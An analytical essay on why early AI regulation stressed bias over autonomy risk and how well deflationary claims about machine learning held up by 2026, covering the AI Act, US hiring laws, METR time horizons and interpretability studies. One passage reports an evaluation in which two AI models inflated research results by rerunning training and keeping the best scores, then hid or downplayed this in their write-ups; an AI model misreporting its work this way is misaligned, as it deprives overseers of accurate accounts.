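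The Council of the EU adopted its common position, or "general approach", on 6 December 2022. ChatGPT had been public for six days, but national ambassadors had already agreed on the text in November. The Council kept the French principle that the requirements for high-risk systems should extend to general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk ways. But these requirements would apply only after the Commission had adapted them in secondary legislation, for which it had 18 months. Developers could avoid the requirements by excluding every high-risk use in their instructions, if they did so in good faith. The Council called the result "a delicate balance" that would boost innovation.

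The Council also narrowed the definition of AI. *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (Pingen, 2023) reports that the Council limited it to systems developed through machine learning or through logic- and knowledge-based approaches. This removed the Commission's third heading, which included statistical approaches. European governments no longer put machine learning in the same class as statistics in general, at least as a matter of law.

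In December, the duties still depended on the list of high-risk uses. A developer had to consider whether somebody might use its model to select employees or assess borrowers, but the model's capability made no difference. Lawmakers added a capability test only in later negotiations. The subtitle of Boine and Rolnick's (2023) *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* describes the difficulty as "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole".

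### American rules for automated decisions

American lawmakers of the same period paid less attention to defining AI and more to the decisions that software helps to make.

Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker and Representative Yvette Clarke introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 and a revised version in February 2022. Congress passed neither. The sponsors were concerned about unfair, biased or inaccurate treatment of consumers and threats to privacy. Their bills addressed "automated decision systems", which could use machine learning, statistics or other data processing. The 2022 bill would have required large companies to assess the effects of such systems on "critical decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care, and to report to the Federal Trade Commission. It also covered suppliers that could reasonably expect their systems to be used in such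 decisions. A language model developer could not have escaped that test merely by leaving recruitment out of its advertising, as it could have under the European Commission's proposal.

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 targets discrimination by sex, race and ethnicity in hiring and promotion. It was written for tools that reduce each candidate to a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation. Before using one, an employer must have an independent audit less than a year old, publish a summary of it and notify candidates in the city. The auditor compares the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool unless another anti-discrimination law forbids it.

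The New York law can cover general-purpose models because it applies to how an employer uses a tool, regardless of what the developer intended. An employer who let a chatbot rank those 200 applications would need an audit if the ranking carried enough weight in the decision. The law's weakness is its narrow scope, which excludes what the same chatbot tells a patient or a programmer.

In March 2022, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, published voluntary guidance titled *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*. The guidance covers only bias, but it distinguishes statistical bias in data and models from bias caused by the habits of institutions and the mistakes of people who build and use the systems. The typical system it considers helps someone decide on a loan, a tenancy or a school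 place. NIST's main complaint was that engineers treated bias as a purely statistical problem, so a focus on bias need not rest on the idea that AI is only statistics.

The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, has the widest scope of the American texts. Despite its title, it mostly uses the term "automated systems", which it defines as any systems that use computation to determine outcomes, aid decisions, collect data or "otherwise interact with individuals and/or communities". It covers those that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. The harms it addresses are unsafe or ineffective systems, discrimination, abuse of personal data, unexplained decisions and the lack of a human to turn to.

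A chatbot easily fits this definition, whatever its developer intends. The Blueprint also asked for testing before deployment, monitoring afterwards, protection against unintended but foreseeable uses, and a willingness to withdraw a system that proves unsafe. Those requests would cover a good deal of autonomy risk, although the examples were mostly familiar ones, such as software for hiring, lending and medical care. But the Blueprint was not binding, so a developer could ignore all of it in November 2022 without breaking any rule.

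## Did the deflationary view cause regulators to put bias before autonomy?

By the autumn of 2022, European and American drafts dealt in detail with software that treats some groups worse than others, but contained much less about general models that might act in ways nobody had planned. Officials who believed that machine learning is only statistics could have written these drafts, but so could officials who had no opinion about machine learning and had read in a newspaper about a biased court algorithm. The deflationary view was a cause only if the drafts would have been different without it.

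### How far ahead was bias?

Several reviews have counted the themes of AI ethics documents. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) sorts 84 documents under eleven principles. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) is a similar review of 36 documents, and *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) is one of 22.

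| Review | Documents | Fairness | Safety or avoiding harm | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 81% | 71% | Not counted separately |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 100% | 81% | 69% |
| Hagendorff | 22 | 82% | 73% | 55% |

Fairness ranks first in all three, modestly ahead of safety. A review of 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020), a human rights organisation, also found growing agreement on both justice and avoiding harm, along with transparency, responsibility and privacy.

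These figures show how many documents mention a theme, not how high a priority it was. The categories are also broad. Jobin and colleagues found that when the documents discussed avoiding harm, they mostly meant discrimination, violations of privacy or bodily injury, so part of the safety column is about bias too. Their heading "freedom and autonomy", which covers 34 documents, concerns people's consent and choice, not autonomy risk. Hagendorff put oversight, control and auditing in a single row, so a yearly check for bias counts as much as a way to shut the system down. The gap between bias and autonomy risk is therefore probably wider than the table suggests.

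Neither Jobin and colleagues nor Hagendorff had a category for long-term risk, but Hagendorff wrote that none of the guidelines discussed AGI. That is wrong, because his sample included the Asilomar principles, the Beijing principles and the 2016 White House report, which all discuss very advanced AI. It also included the charter of OpenAI, a company founded to build AGI.

Hagendorff also changed his mind about how much the supposed omission mattered. In his 2019 preprint he called it the "most striking" gap in the guidelines. In the published article he lists it among the omissions "that can be justified", since the technology is "purely speculative". He suggests that most of the guidelines came from people with computer science backgrounds, and that "real" experts generally consider the idea of strong AI rather absurd. Hagendorff is therefore judging what belongs in an ethics document based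 on a capability forecast. It is harder to show that the same forecast guided the people who wrote the guidelines.

### What the view would predict

There is a good case that the deflationary view led regulators to put bias before autonomy. Anyone who sees machine learning as fitting patterns to data will soon ask where the data came from and what prejudices they record. If they also think AGI is remote, they have a reason to leave the more dramatic autonomy risks for later.

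The best-known documents give little support to the idea that the deflationary view was the main reason regulators put bias before autonomy. If it were, documents that make deflationary claims should give bias more priority than documents that don't, and a draft's priorities should change when its claims do. The OECD made none of these claims and still asked for fairness. In 2016 the House of Commons committee wrote that translation programs do not understand language, but it also quoted Stephen Hawking's warning about superintelligence. The European Parliament's AIDA committee softened Axel Voss's statement that AI does not understand its actions, and in the same revision gave discrimination more weight. These are only a few prominent documents, so they cannot rule out a general tendency.

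The deflationary view explains what officials left out better than what they included. JASON's scientists recommended only modest research on AGI because they saw no sign that it was near. The reason officials left out advanced AI may differ from the reason they included bias.

### Harms that officials could point to

The most obvious reason to write rules about bias was that biased systems had hurt people. Claire Boine, a legal scholar at the European University Institute, makes this case in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026). She argues that European officials learned what AI was and what could go wrong with it from a run of scandals that began around 2016.

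One of the first concerned COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with what they did over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

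Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both findings can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups, 70% of the people a program flags reoffend, as do 30% of the people it does not flag.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged as risky | 50 | 10 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 15 | 3 |
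| All who do not reoffend | 50 | 66 |
| Share of those people who carry a flag | 30% | 5% |

The flag means the same thing in both groups, yet people in group A who never reoffend are more than six times as likely to get one as those in the other group. The program can't remove this difference and keep the flag's meaning the same unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or its predictions are perfect. Lawyers and statisticians can argue about which kind of equality matters more without asking whether the program understands crime.

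In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for women with darker skin but never exceeded 0.8% for men with lighter skin. Gebru later co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", but these error rates would be just as damaging to the three companies if their programs understood the photographs.

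The Dutch case did the most harm. The tax authority's fraud detection algorithm wrongly flagged thousands of families who received childcare benefits, most of them with dual nationality. The authority stopped their payments and demanded money back, and many fell into serious debt. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

If such cases drove policy, the emphasis on bias should come after them, and the new rules should cover the areas where they happened. Both are largely true. ProPublica published its COMPAS investigation five months before the White House report of October 2016. Boine writes that the AI Act's list of high-risk uses "reads like a catalogue of the algorithmic scandals". Policing and justice match COMPAS, access to public benefits matches the Dutch affair, and employment matches a tool that Amazon trained on ten years of job applications, which learned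 to mark down résumés containing the word "women's".

The list does not match the scandals perfectly, since it includes critical infrastructure, which had no comparable scandal. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, an app harvested the Facebook data of millions of people so that campaigns could target them with political messages, but the Commission's 2021 list had no entry for political advertising. The Commission had set out its general approach in a white paper in February 2020, eleven months before the Dutch government fell, so the Dutch affair may have strengthened the emphasis on discrimination in Brussels but could hardly have started it.

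Boine infers the scandals' influence mainly from this resemblance and does not trace it through successive drafts. Officials might have produced a similar list by asking in which areas a decision can ruin someone's life. Still, the timing supports her account, as does the fact that the harms were public, specific and easy to explain to a minister.

Her essay also suggests why deflationary language and concern about bias so often appear together. Officials at the time knew AI mostly as programs that score, rank and classify people. It was natural to call these programs statistical, and they also produced the scandals. Deflationary language and concern about bias would therefore appear in the same documents even if neither led to the other.

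Documented harm cannot be the whole explanation, though, because bias was not the only documented harm. Self-driving cars had already been in accidents, and *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) counts those accidents and autonomous weapons among the issues that researchers already called "near-term". A self-driving car that hits someone is a clear case of autonomy risk, yet the Commission left vehicles to their own safety laws and excluded military systems altogether.

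### Laws that were ready to extend

Legislators usually build on existing law. If that law led them to put bias before autonomy, we should expect the new rules to borrow its structure, differ between countries as the older laws do, and have gaps where those laws don't apply.

Boine describes the EU's AI Act as fundamentally a product safety regulation. Product law requires an article to be safe for the use its manufacturer intends. It has always dealt with machines that malfunction, which helps explain why the Commission's proposal included stop buttons and resistance to faults as well as checks on training data.

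American lawmakers, by contrast, started from strong, long-standing laws against employment discrimination. Since the 1970s, US regulators have compared the rates at which employers select different groups, and New York City's audit of hiring tools applies that comparison to software. The audit doesn't require a stop button because anti-discrimination law never needed one. The difference between Brussels and New York therefore reflects the law each already had, and nothing suggests that New York's lawmakers had a lower opinion of machine learning.

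Existing law also accounts for the most serious gap in the 2021 proposal. Product law depends on declared purposes, so a language model escaped the proposal if its developer declared no high-risk purpose. This gap could have arisen even if nobody believed that such a model was harmless or only statistics.

But legislators choose which law to extend, and their beliefs about AI could affect that choice. Governments license nuclear reactors before they run and approve medicines before they are sold. According to Boine, people who worry about the most capable systems compare AI to nuclear weapons and want controls on its development, while people who think of AI as software for making decisions turn to privacy law and consumer protection. An official who regarded machine learning as a statistical tool would probably find the nuclear comparison absurd. The deflationary view could plausibly have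 influenced the AI Act in this way, although the Commission's proposal contains no direct evidence that it did.

### What companies wanted

Companies had reasons to prefer some subjects to others. If they had set the priorities, we would expect topics that are cheap to address to come first, duties to be voluntary, and industry to be heavily involved wherever the texts changed.

There is evidence for the first two. Hagendorff found that the most common themes, including fairness, privacy and accountability, were those for which engineers had or could develop a technical fix. Several large technology companies already offered tools for reducing bias. Industry guidelines covered 9.1 topics on average, compared with 10.8 for guidelines from science. Jobin and colleagues found that private-sector documents mentioned discrimination, which is often illegal, significantly less often than fairness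 or unwanted bias. For transparency, the private sector mostly proposed technical solutions, while data protection offices and nonprofits tended to ask for audits.

Companies may have recommended fairness because they had tools for it, or they may have built the tools because COMPAS and Gender Shades had embarrassed the industry. The availability of the tools is consistent with either explanation.

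Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024), in *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, look for industry influence in the wording of the 2019 guidelines by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group. They argue that the group took the spread of AI for granted and treated ethics as a "fire extinguisher" for dealing with damage after companies have decided what to build. The checklist at the end includes questions such as "Did you assess the type and scope of data in your data sets?", which only a manager or developer could answer. The group also discussed conflicts between ethical principles, but not conflicts between ethics and profit, such as the one in Amazon's hiring tool between fairness and the wish to screen applicants cheaply.

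Their reading is persuasive about who would apply the guidelines, but it is weaker evidence of who won which argument, because a close reading of the final text cannot show that. They also accept that the group had no mandate to write binding rules, so companies may not have been the reason the assessment was voluntary.

The most useful evidence on the ranking itself comes from a later period. In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) compare the 2019 guidelines with the final AI Act and a 2025 voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. They find the two later texts more oriented towards industry than the guidelines. They point out that technology companies spend more on lobbying in Brussels than any other sector, and they describe the code as a joint product of regulators and industry.

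Yet the code deals at length with large-scale risks from powerful models, and much less with the social questions that the expert group had raised. If industry had used its influence mainly to keep attention on bias and away from dangerous capabilities, attention should have shifted further towards bias as that influence grew. Oleart and Flores Moleón see a common idea, that AI poses technical problems which companies can help to manage. If policy treats AI this way, companies can accept rules that put either bias or dangerous capabilities first. Lobbying therefore explains why the rules were soft better than it explains why bias came first.

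### Two camps of experts

Officials' priorities might also have depended on which experts they listened to. Baum divided those who spoke publicly about AI into "presentists", who want attention on existing and near-term systems, and "futurists", who want it on radically transformative AI. If the choice of experts decided priorities, presentists should have outnumbered futurists at official events, and policy should have changed when the mix of invited experts changed.

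In Washington, many speakers at events the White House sponsored in 2016 stressed short-term concerns over those about AGI, according to a report that Baum quotes. He adds that presentists are well received in government because politicians and the public also care more about the near term. Boine writes that after ChatGPT appeared, European legislators had little evidence about general-purpose models and turned to researchers who had studied the dangers of very capable systems. The new provisions reflected those researchers' concerns.

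Some presentists held their position because they thought little of machine learning, but Prunkl and Whittlestone list three reasons for working on current applications. A researcher may think that people alive today come first, that advanced AI is distant or hard to predict, or that today's problems are as serious as any to come. Only the belief that advanced AI is distant belongs to the deflationary view.

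Baum's comparison with other fields supports the same conclusion. In a dispute within nanotechnology, the mainstream majority wanted money and attention to go to existing and near-term work rather than to speculative machines. Governments have also given climate change a low priority, and one explanation is that most of the harm lies in the future. Neither preference for the present depended on a view of machine learning, so a similar preference in AI policy need not depend on one either.

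Prunkl and Whittlestone also object to the division itself, because "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions:

- how advanced the AI is
- how far ahead its effects lie
- how certain those effects are
- how extreme they could be

Bias from a simple program used today could entrench inequality for generations, so it is a problem of current technology with long-term effects. They worried that dividing issues into near-term and long-term led researchers to neglect those in between, such as changes over the next five to ten years and systems more advanced than those of 2020 but well short of AGI. The large language models of the following years fit that last description rather well. The neglect is easier to explain by a debate with only two sides than by a belief that such models were impossible.

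People who thought highly of AI did not reliably worry about controlling it either. Officials who saw it as the key to national power mostly concluded that they needed more of it. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", and in 2021 an American commission wrote that the breakthrough had "shocked other nations into action". Boine retells this story and connects it with policies that include $52 billion in subsidies for American chip factories.

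### Does talk of distant risks distract from present ones?

In 2016, Kate Crawford complained that worry about superhuman machines was "a distraction". If attention is limited, the time legislators spend on superintelligence leaves them less time to help people whom software has already harmed. This argument gave presentists a reason to keep distant risks out of legislation, not just ignore them, even if those risks are real.

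The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its present effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

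In the experiments, headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were considerably more concerned about the immediate harms, regardless of what they had read. The experiments therefore don't support the idea that public concern about one risk can grow only if concern about another shrinks.

Critics who make the charge of distraction can reply that they meant competition for resources, not public worry. In the passage that Baum quotes, Crawford complained that warnings about superintelligence had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". Survey participants can worry about two things at once, but money and conference programmes are limited, and a parliamentary committee short of time has to choose between topics. Reading a few headlines is also a weak substitute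 for years of news coverage. The experiments therefore answer the claim about public opinion but don't settle what happens inside ministries, foundations and research councils.

A European case bears on that second question. The High-Level Expert Group cut back its passage on long-term concerns but did not adopt firmer language on present harms as a result. Baum argues that the two camps could often help each other, since technical research and policy can improve both near-term and long-term AI. For example, a duty to test a system before release can reveal both discrimination and unexpected behaviour. The Commission's 2021 proposal combined such duties for high-risk systems without obvious conflict.

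### Where the view made a difference

The deflationary view had its clearest effect on Britain's 2017 weapons doctrine, which used the claim about machine understanding, and no considerations of bias, to define which weapons counted as autonomous.

The forecast that AGI was remote or unrealistic probably also influenced JASON's advice to the Pentagon, where it was the stated reason for doing little about AGI. It probably influenced the High-Level Expert Group's final version too, because the members' dispute over AGI was partly about what AI might become. But the members also wanted to write a practical guide, which was another reason to cut the passage on long-term concerns, and the published record does not show which reason mattered more.

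In other documents, the deflationary view was used to justify conclusions that also had other support. Voss feared that Europe would fall behind economically, and the AIDA committee pointed to discrimination that had already happened. The White House said in 2016 that a different forecast would have made little difference to its near-term policies.

The deflationary view made no visible difference to the OECD's principles, the House of Commons report on algorithms, the American bills on automated decisions or New York's hiring law. Known harms and existing law easily explain their focus on fairness. The Commission's AI Act proposal probably belongs in the same group, since it included statistical techniques in its definition of AI and still required human control of high-risk systems. The Commission may have chosen product law because it thought of AI as an ordinary tool, but the scandals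 and its long experience with product safety would have led it to that choice anyway.

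## Did large language models prove the claims about ability and understanding wrong?

Most claims that the deflationary view's supporters made about machines' abilities have turned out to be wrong. Their claim about how the machines work is still largely true, and researchers still disagree over their claim about understanding.

### The forecasts, graded

Few officials made dated predictions. Most described AI as it was at the time, and later changes in the technology don't make those descriptions wrong. But the officials were planning for the years ahead, so it matters how long each description stayed true.

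| Statement | Who made it | When they wrote it | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is "still domain-specific" | High-Level Expert Group, December 2018 | True | False |
| AI is confined to narrow specialities such as chess and face recognition | Voss's draft, November 2021 | Already doubtful | False |
| AI is "no more than a tool that provides recommendations and predictions" | AIDA committee, April 2022 | False | False |
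| Deep learning advances one domain at a time, with no sign of a revolution in AGI | JASON, January 2017 | True | First half false, second half hard to defend |
| It is "by no means impossible" that deep learning will manage to discuss a street scene | JASON, January 2017 | Untested | Correct |
| General AI is "very unlikely" within 20 years | Holdren and Smith, October 2016 | Reasonable | Open until 2036, but too confident |
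| General AI is "many decades" away | Congressional Research Service, November 2019 | A common view | Open, but doubtful |
| Weapons that understand higher-level intent are unlikely "for many years, if at all" | Ministry of Defence, 2017 | No agreed test | No agreed test |

The expert group could defend "domain-specific" in 2018, when translation and face recognition needed separate programs. Voss had less excuse in November 2021, because GPT-3 had been available for more than a year and could translate, summarise and write simple code without separate training for each. The claim could still hold if text prediction counted as a single task, but nobody used "narrow AI" to mean a task that includes translation, programming and mathematics.

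The AIDA committee's statement is ambiguous, because "prediction" has a technical sense in which it is still all a language model does. Developers now run such models in a loop, an arrangement engineers call an *agent*. The model writes a command as text, ordinary software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. Each command is a prediction of text, but running it can delete a file or start an experiment. The committee's description was already wrong about self-driving cars in 2022, and it is now wrong about a much larger class of software.

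JASON's scientists deserve credit for their example of the accordion player. Models that accept images can now discuss whether a bystander is likely to put money in the player's tip bag. Language models also write verse in Russian, which resembles one of the milestones the White House suggested watching for. But they were trained on a great deal of Russian poetry, so this may not be the transfer between languages that the researchers meant.

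### An algorithm that experts had looked for

The forecasts about general AI are harder to judge, because models have become very good at some kinds of intellectual work, including mathematics and theoretical computer science, and remain poor at others.

In the 3SUM problem, a program has to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Decades of work had produced only slight improvements that left the exponent at 2, so researchers hypothesized that no method can lower it. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, which takes about n³ steps. Many other results in the field depend on these two assumptions.

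*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both hypotheses, which ruled out any improvement in the exponent, however small. Its exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a million numbers, the first cuts the number of steps by about 1%, ignoring the extra overhead of a more complicated method, so nobody will notice a faster program.

The new method multiplies two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the product are needed. Earlier methods computed either each needed entry separately or the whole product. The new one takes Don Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm for computing the whole product and drops the operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. Researchers already knew how to convert 3SUM and the shortest-route problem into problems of this type, so the new method saves work on those too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams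 had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success.

An Anthropic employee asked an internal model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions whose security assumed that a related problem was hard. The model instead developed the algorithm, in a session of 16 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the result. After they finished writing, Anthropic used a model to verify the main theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

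John Launchbury of DARPA had said that statistical learning had minimal ability to reason, and it is hard to see how that description fits this work. The main ingredients, including Coppersmith's algorithm and the conversions between problems, were already in the literature, but the same is true of much good human mathematics.

A better reservation is that success in mathematics is weaker evidence about work that nobody can check quickly, such as choosing what to study next. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the gains in coding and mathematics have come from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for answers that pass a check. This training works best where a computer can do the checking.

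### How long can models work alone?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, collects METR's figures by year.

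| Year | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | About 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 hours |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |

That is a 1,440-fold increase, or ten and a half doublings, in about four years. In November 2026 METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

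A horizon of 12 hours does not mean that the model runs for 12 hours, or that it can do half of everything people do in that time. The tasks come mostly from software, and the ratio between two horizons does not measure how much harder the work became. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. The tenfold increase from GPT-4 to o1 was therefore easier than it looks in the table, and the later increase from 40 minutes to 12 hours was a larger achievement.

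Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's published figures on their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's criticism applies to extending the curve to ordinary research work, not to the measured gains on the test tasks. It is still a strong reason not to treat a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of an employee's work.

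### Research that models still do badly

The research group Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

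On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but the figure fell to 15% after allowing for how much it slowed training. The improvement seemed to come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models overstated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a method has no effect and chance alone makes the scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the true value by about 1.5 points on average. The models' transcripts include remarks that this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

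Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not match the human paper's result, even though the paper was probably in their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that both having an idea and carrying it out are bottlenecks. They also write that progress has been exceptionally fast and that these models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

Other tests of open-ended work gave similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, as Newsroom America reports, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and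 GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary of these findings before METR approved it. A separate, heavily redacted METR study in November suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Models can apparently speed up research a great deal while people still choose the questions and judge the answers.

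General AI, which the White House defined as AI able to match people across the full range of cognitive tasks, did not exist in December 2026. John Holdren and Megan Smith's forecast has not been proved wrong, but it covers another ten years.

Their confidence is harder to defend. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a 2023 survey in which almost 3,000 AI researchers gave even odds that AI would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Anyone who gives even odds for 2047 can hardly rule out 2036. The researchers also thought that an AI might be able to download and fine-tune an open-source language model on its own as soon as 2028. In 2026, the agents in Epoch's test were already designing and running such training themselves, though they had no internet connection and so couldn't download a model. Reaching one milestone early doesn't show when AI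 will be able to do every job. Still, the White House's footnote about the poor record of long-range forecasts has aged better than its forecast.

### What a prediction objective leaves open

The claim about mechanism has needed only a small amendment. Developers still train models by adjusting parameters to fit data, although the data now include the model's own attempts and the rewards for them, as well as human-written text. But a training objective specifies only which outputs score well, not how the network produces them.

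Suppose a training text contains all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers, such as 36 + 59 = 95. One program could store all the answers in a table, and another could add the digits and carry. Both would predict every answer perfectly, so both would have zero loss on the answers. "It just predicts the next word" would be true of both programs, but only the second would get 136 + 259 right.

Researchers therefore need experiments to tell whether a network has learned something like the table or something like the rule. They have begun to do this by examining the numbers inside networks and changing them.

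### The Othello network

Kenneth Li and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares and flip any line of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they trained a small GPT-type network on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", to predict a legal next move. They did not give it the rules or tell it that there was a board. In the main data set, a computer had chosen each move at random from the legal ones, so the network had no strategy to imitate. There are also far too many possible games to memorise.

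The trained network almost never predicted an illegal move. To find out how, the team trained a second, much smaller network, called a *probe*, to identify the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the numbers inside the first. The best probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong. A probe trained on a network with random parameters got roughly a quarter of them wrong.

A successful probe shows only an association. The board might be readable from those numbers without affecting the predictions, like the barometer needle in Judea Pearl's example. To test this, the team altered the numbers until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network continue. Its predictions averaged 0.12 errors per case when judged against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The intervention worked even for positions that no legal game can reach.

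The first probes were fairly complex, so they may have been computing part of the board themselves rather than reading it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, largely removed this doubt by applying the simplest kind of probe, a weighted sum, to the same network. The probe does badly at telling black discs from white, but it is about 99% accurate at telling the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. Storing the board this way is convenient for a network that predicts moves for both sides in turn. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the test to several other language models, some already trained on ordinary text, and recovered the board from those too.

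Othello is a favourable case because it has a few exact rules and a team can generate as many random games as it wants. Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a much less favourable result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), when they trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks gave valid directions nearly every time without learning an accurate map of the city. The map that the team reconstructed from the networks' output contained streets that could not exist, and when the team closed 1% of the real streets, one network's accuracy fell from almost 100% to 67%.

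### Inside a commercial model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, applied similar methods to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answered Austin, and a pattern of activity that stood for Texas appeared inside it before it answered. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. It had identified the state and then the state's capital, rather than simply recalling a phrase in which Dallas and Austin occur together.

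The team also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One set of internal patterns estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out that it had to end in 5, and together they gave 95. Nobody had taught the model this method, which is neither a memorized table of sums nor the carrying rule that children learn. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, which was not what it had done. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had thought that no model trained only on text could do simple arithmetic, but this model got the sum right.

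Lindsey's team, who work for the company that sells the model, wrote that their technique gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The evidence is still enough to reject the idea that such networks contain nothing but word associations. The larger models of 2026 probably rely on both calculations like the Othello board and patchy substitutes like the New York map, in proportions that vary by subject.

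### What counts as understanding?

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing in May and June 2022, half a year before ChatGPT's release. In the survey, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. When the statement also allowed other data, such as images, 67% agreed. The type of training data therefore mattered to about one respondent in six, and Bender and Koller had built their case on that point.

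In lecture slides, Bender (2026) still makes the octopus argument that a system trained only on form learns only patterns in form. Models' new proofs and their ability to complete longer tasks do not refute this, because she and Koller defined understanding as recovering what a speaker intends to communicate, and a model might prove theorems without doing that.

The Othello experiments come closer to a refutation. The network was trained only on lists of moves, which are pure form, yet it built an internal representation of a board it had never been shown. Bender could reply that the board is itself a pattern in the moves, because the rules and the moves together determine it exactly, whereas nothing links the word "window" to windows so tightly. That reply is sound, but in making it Bender would be conceding that patterns in form can include the structure of whatever produced the form, which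 weakens the claim that the octopus would have to memorise its replies.

Bender and Koller's argument was about systems that learn from text alone, and they allowed that links between text and the world might teach a model meaning. Many models now also train on images, and an agent that runs an experiment and reads the result receives information that no speaker put into words. The argument therefore needs at least an extension to cover the leading models of 2026.

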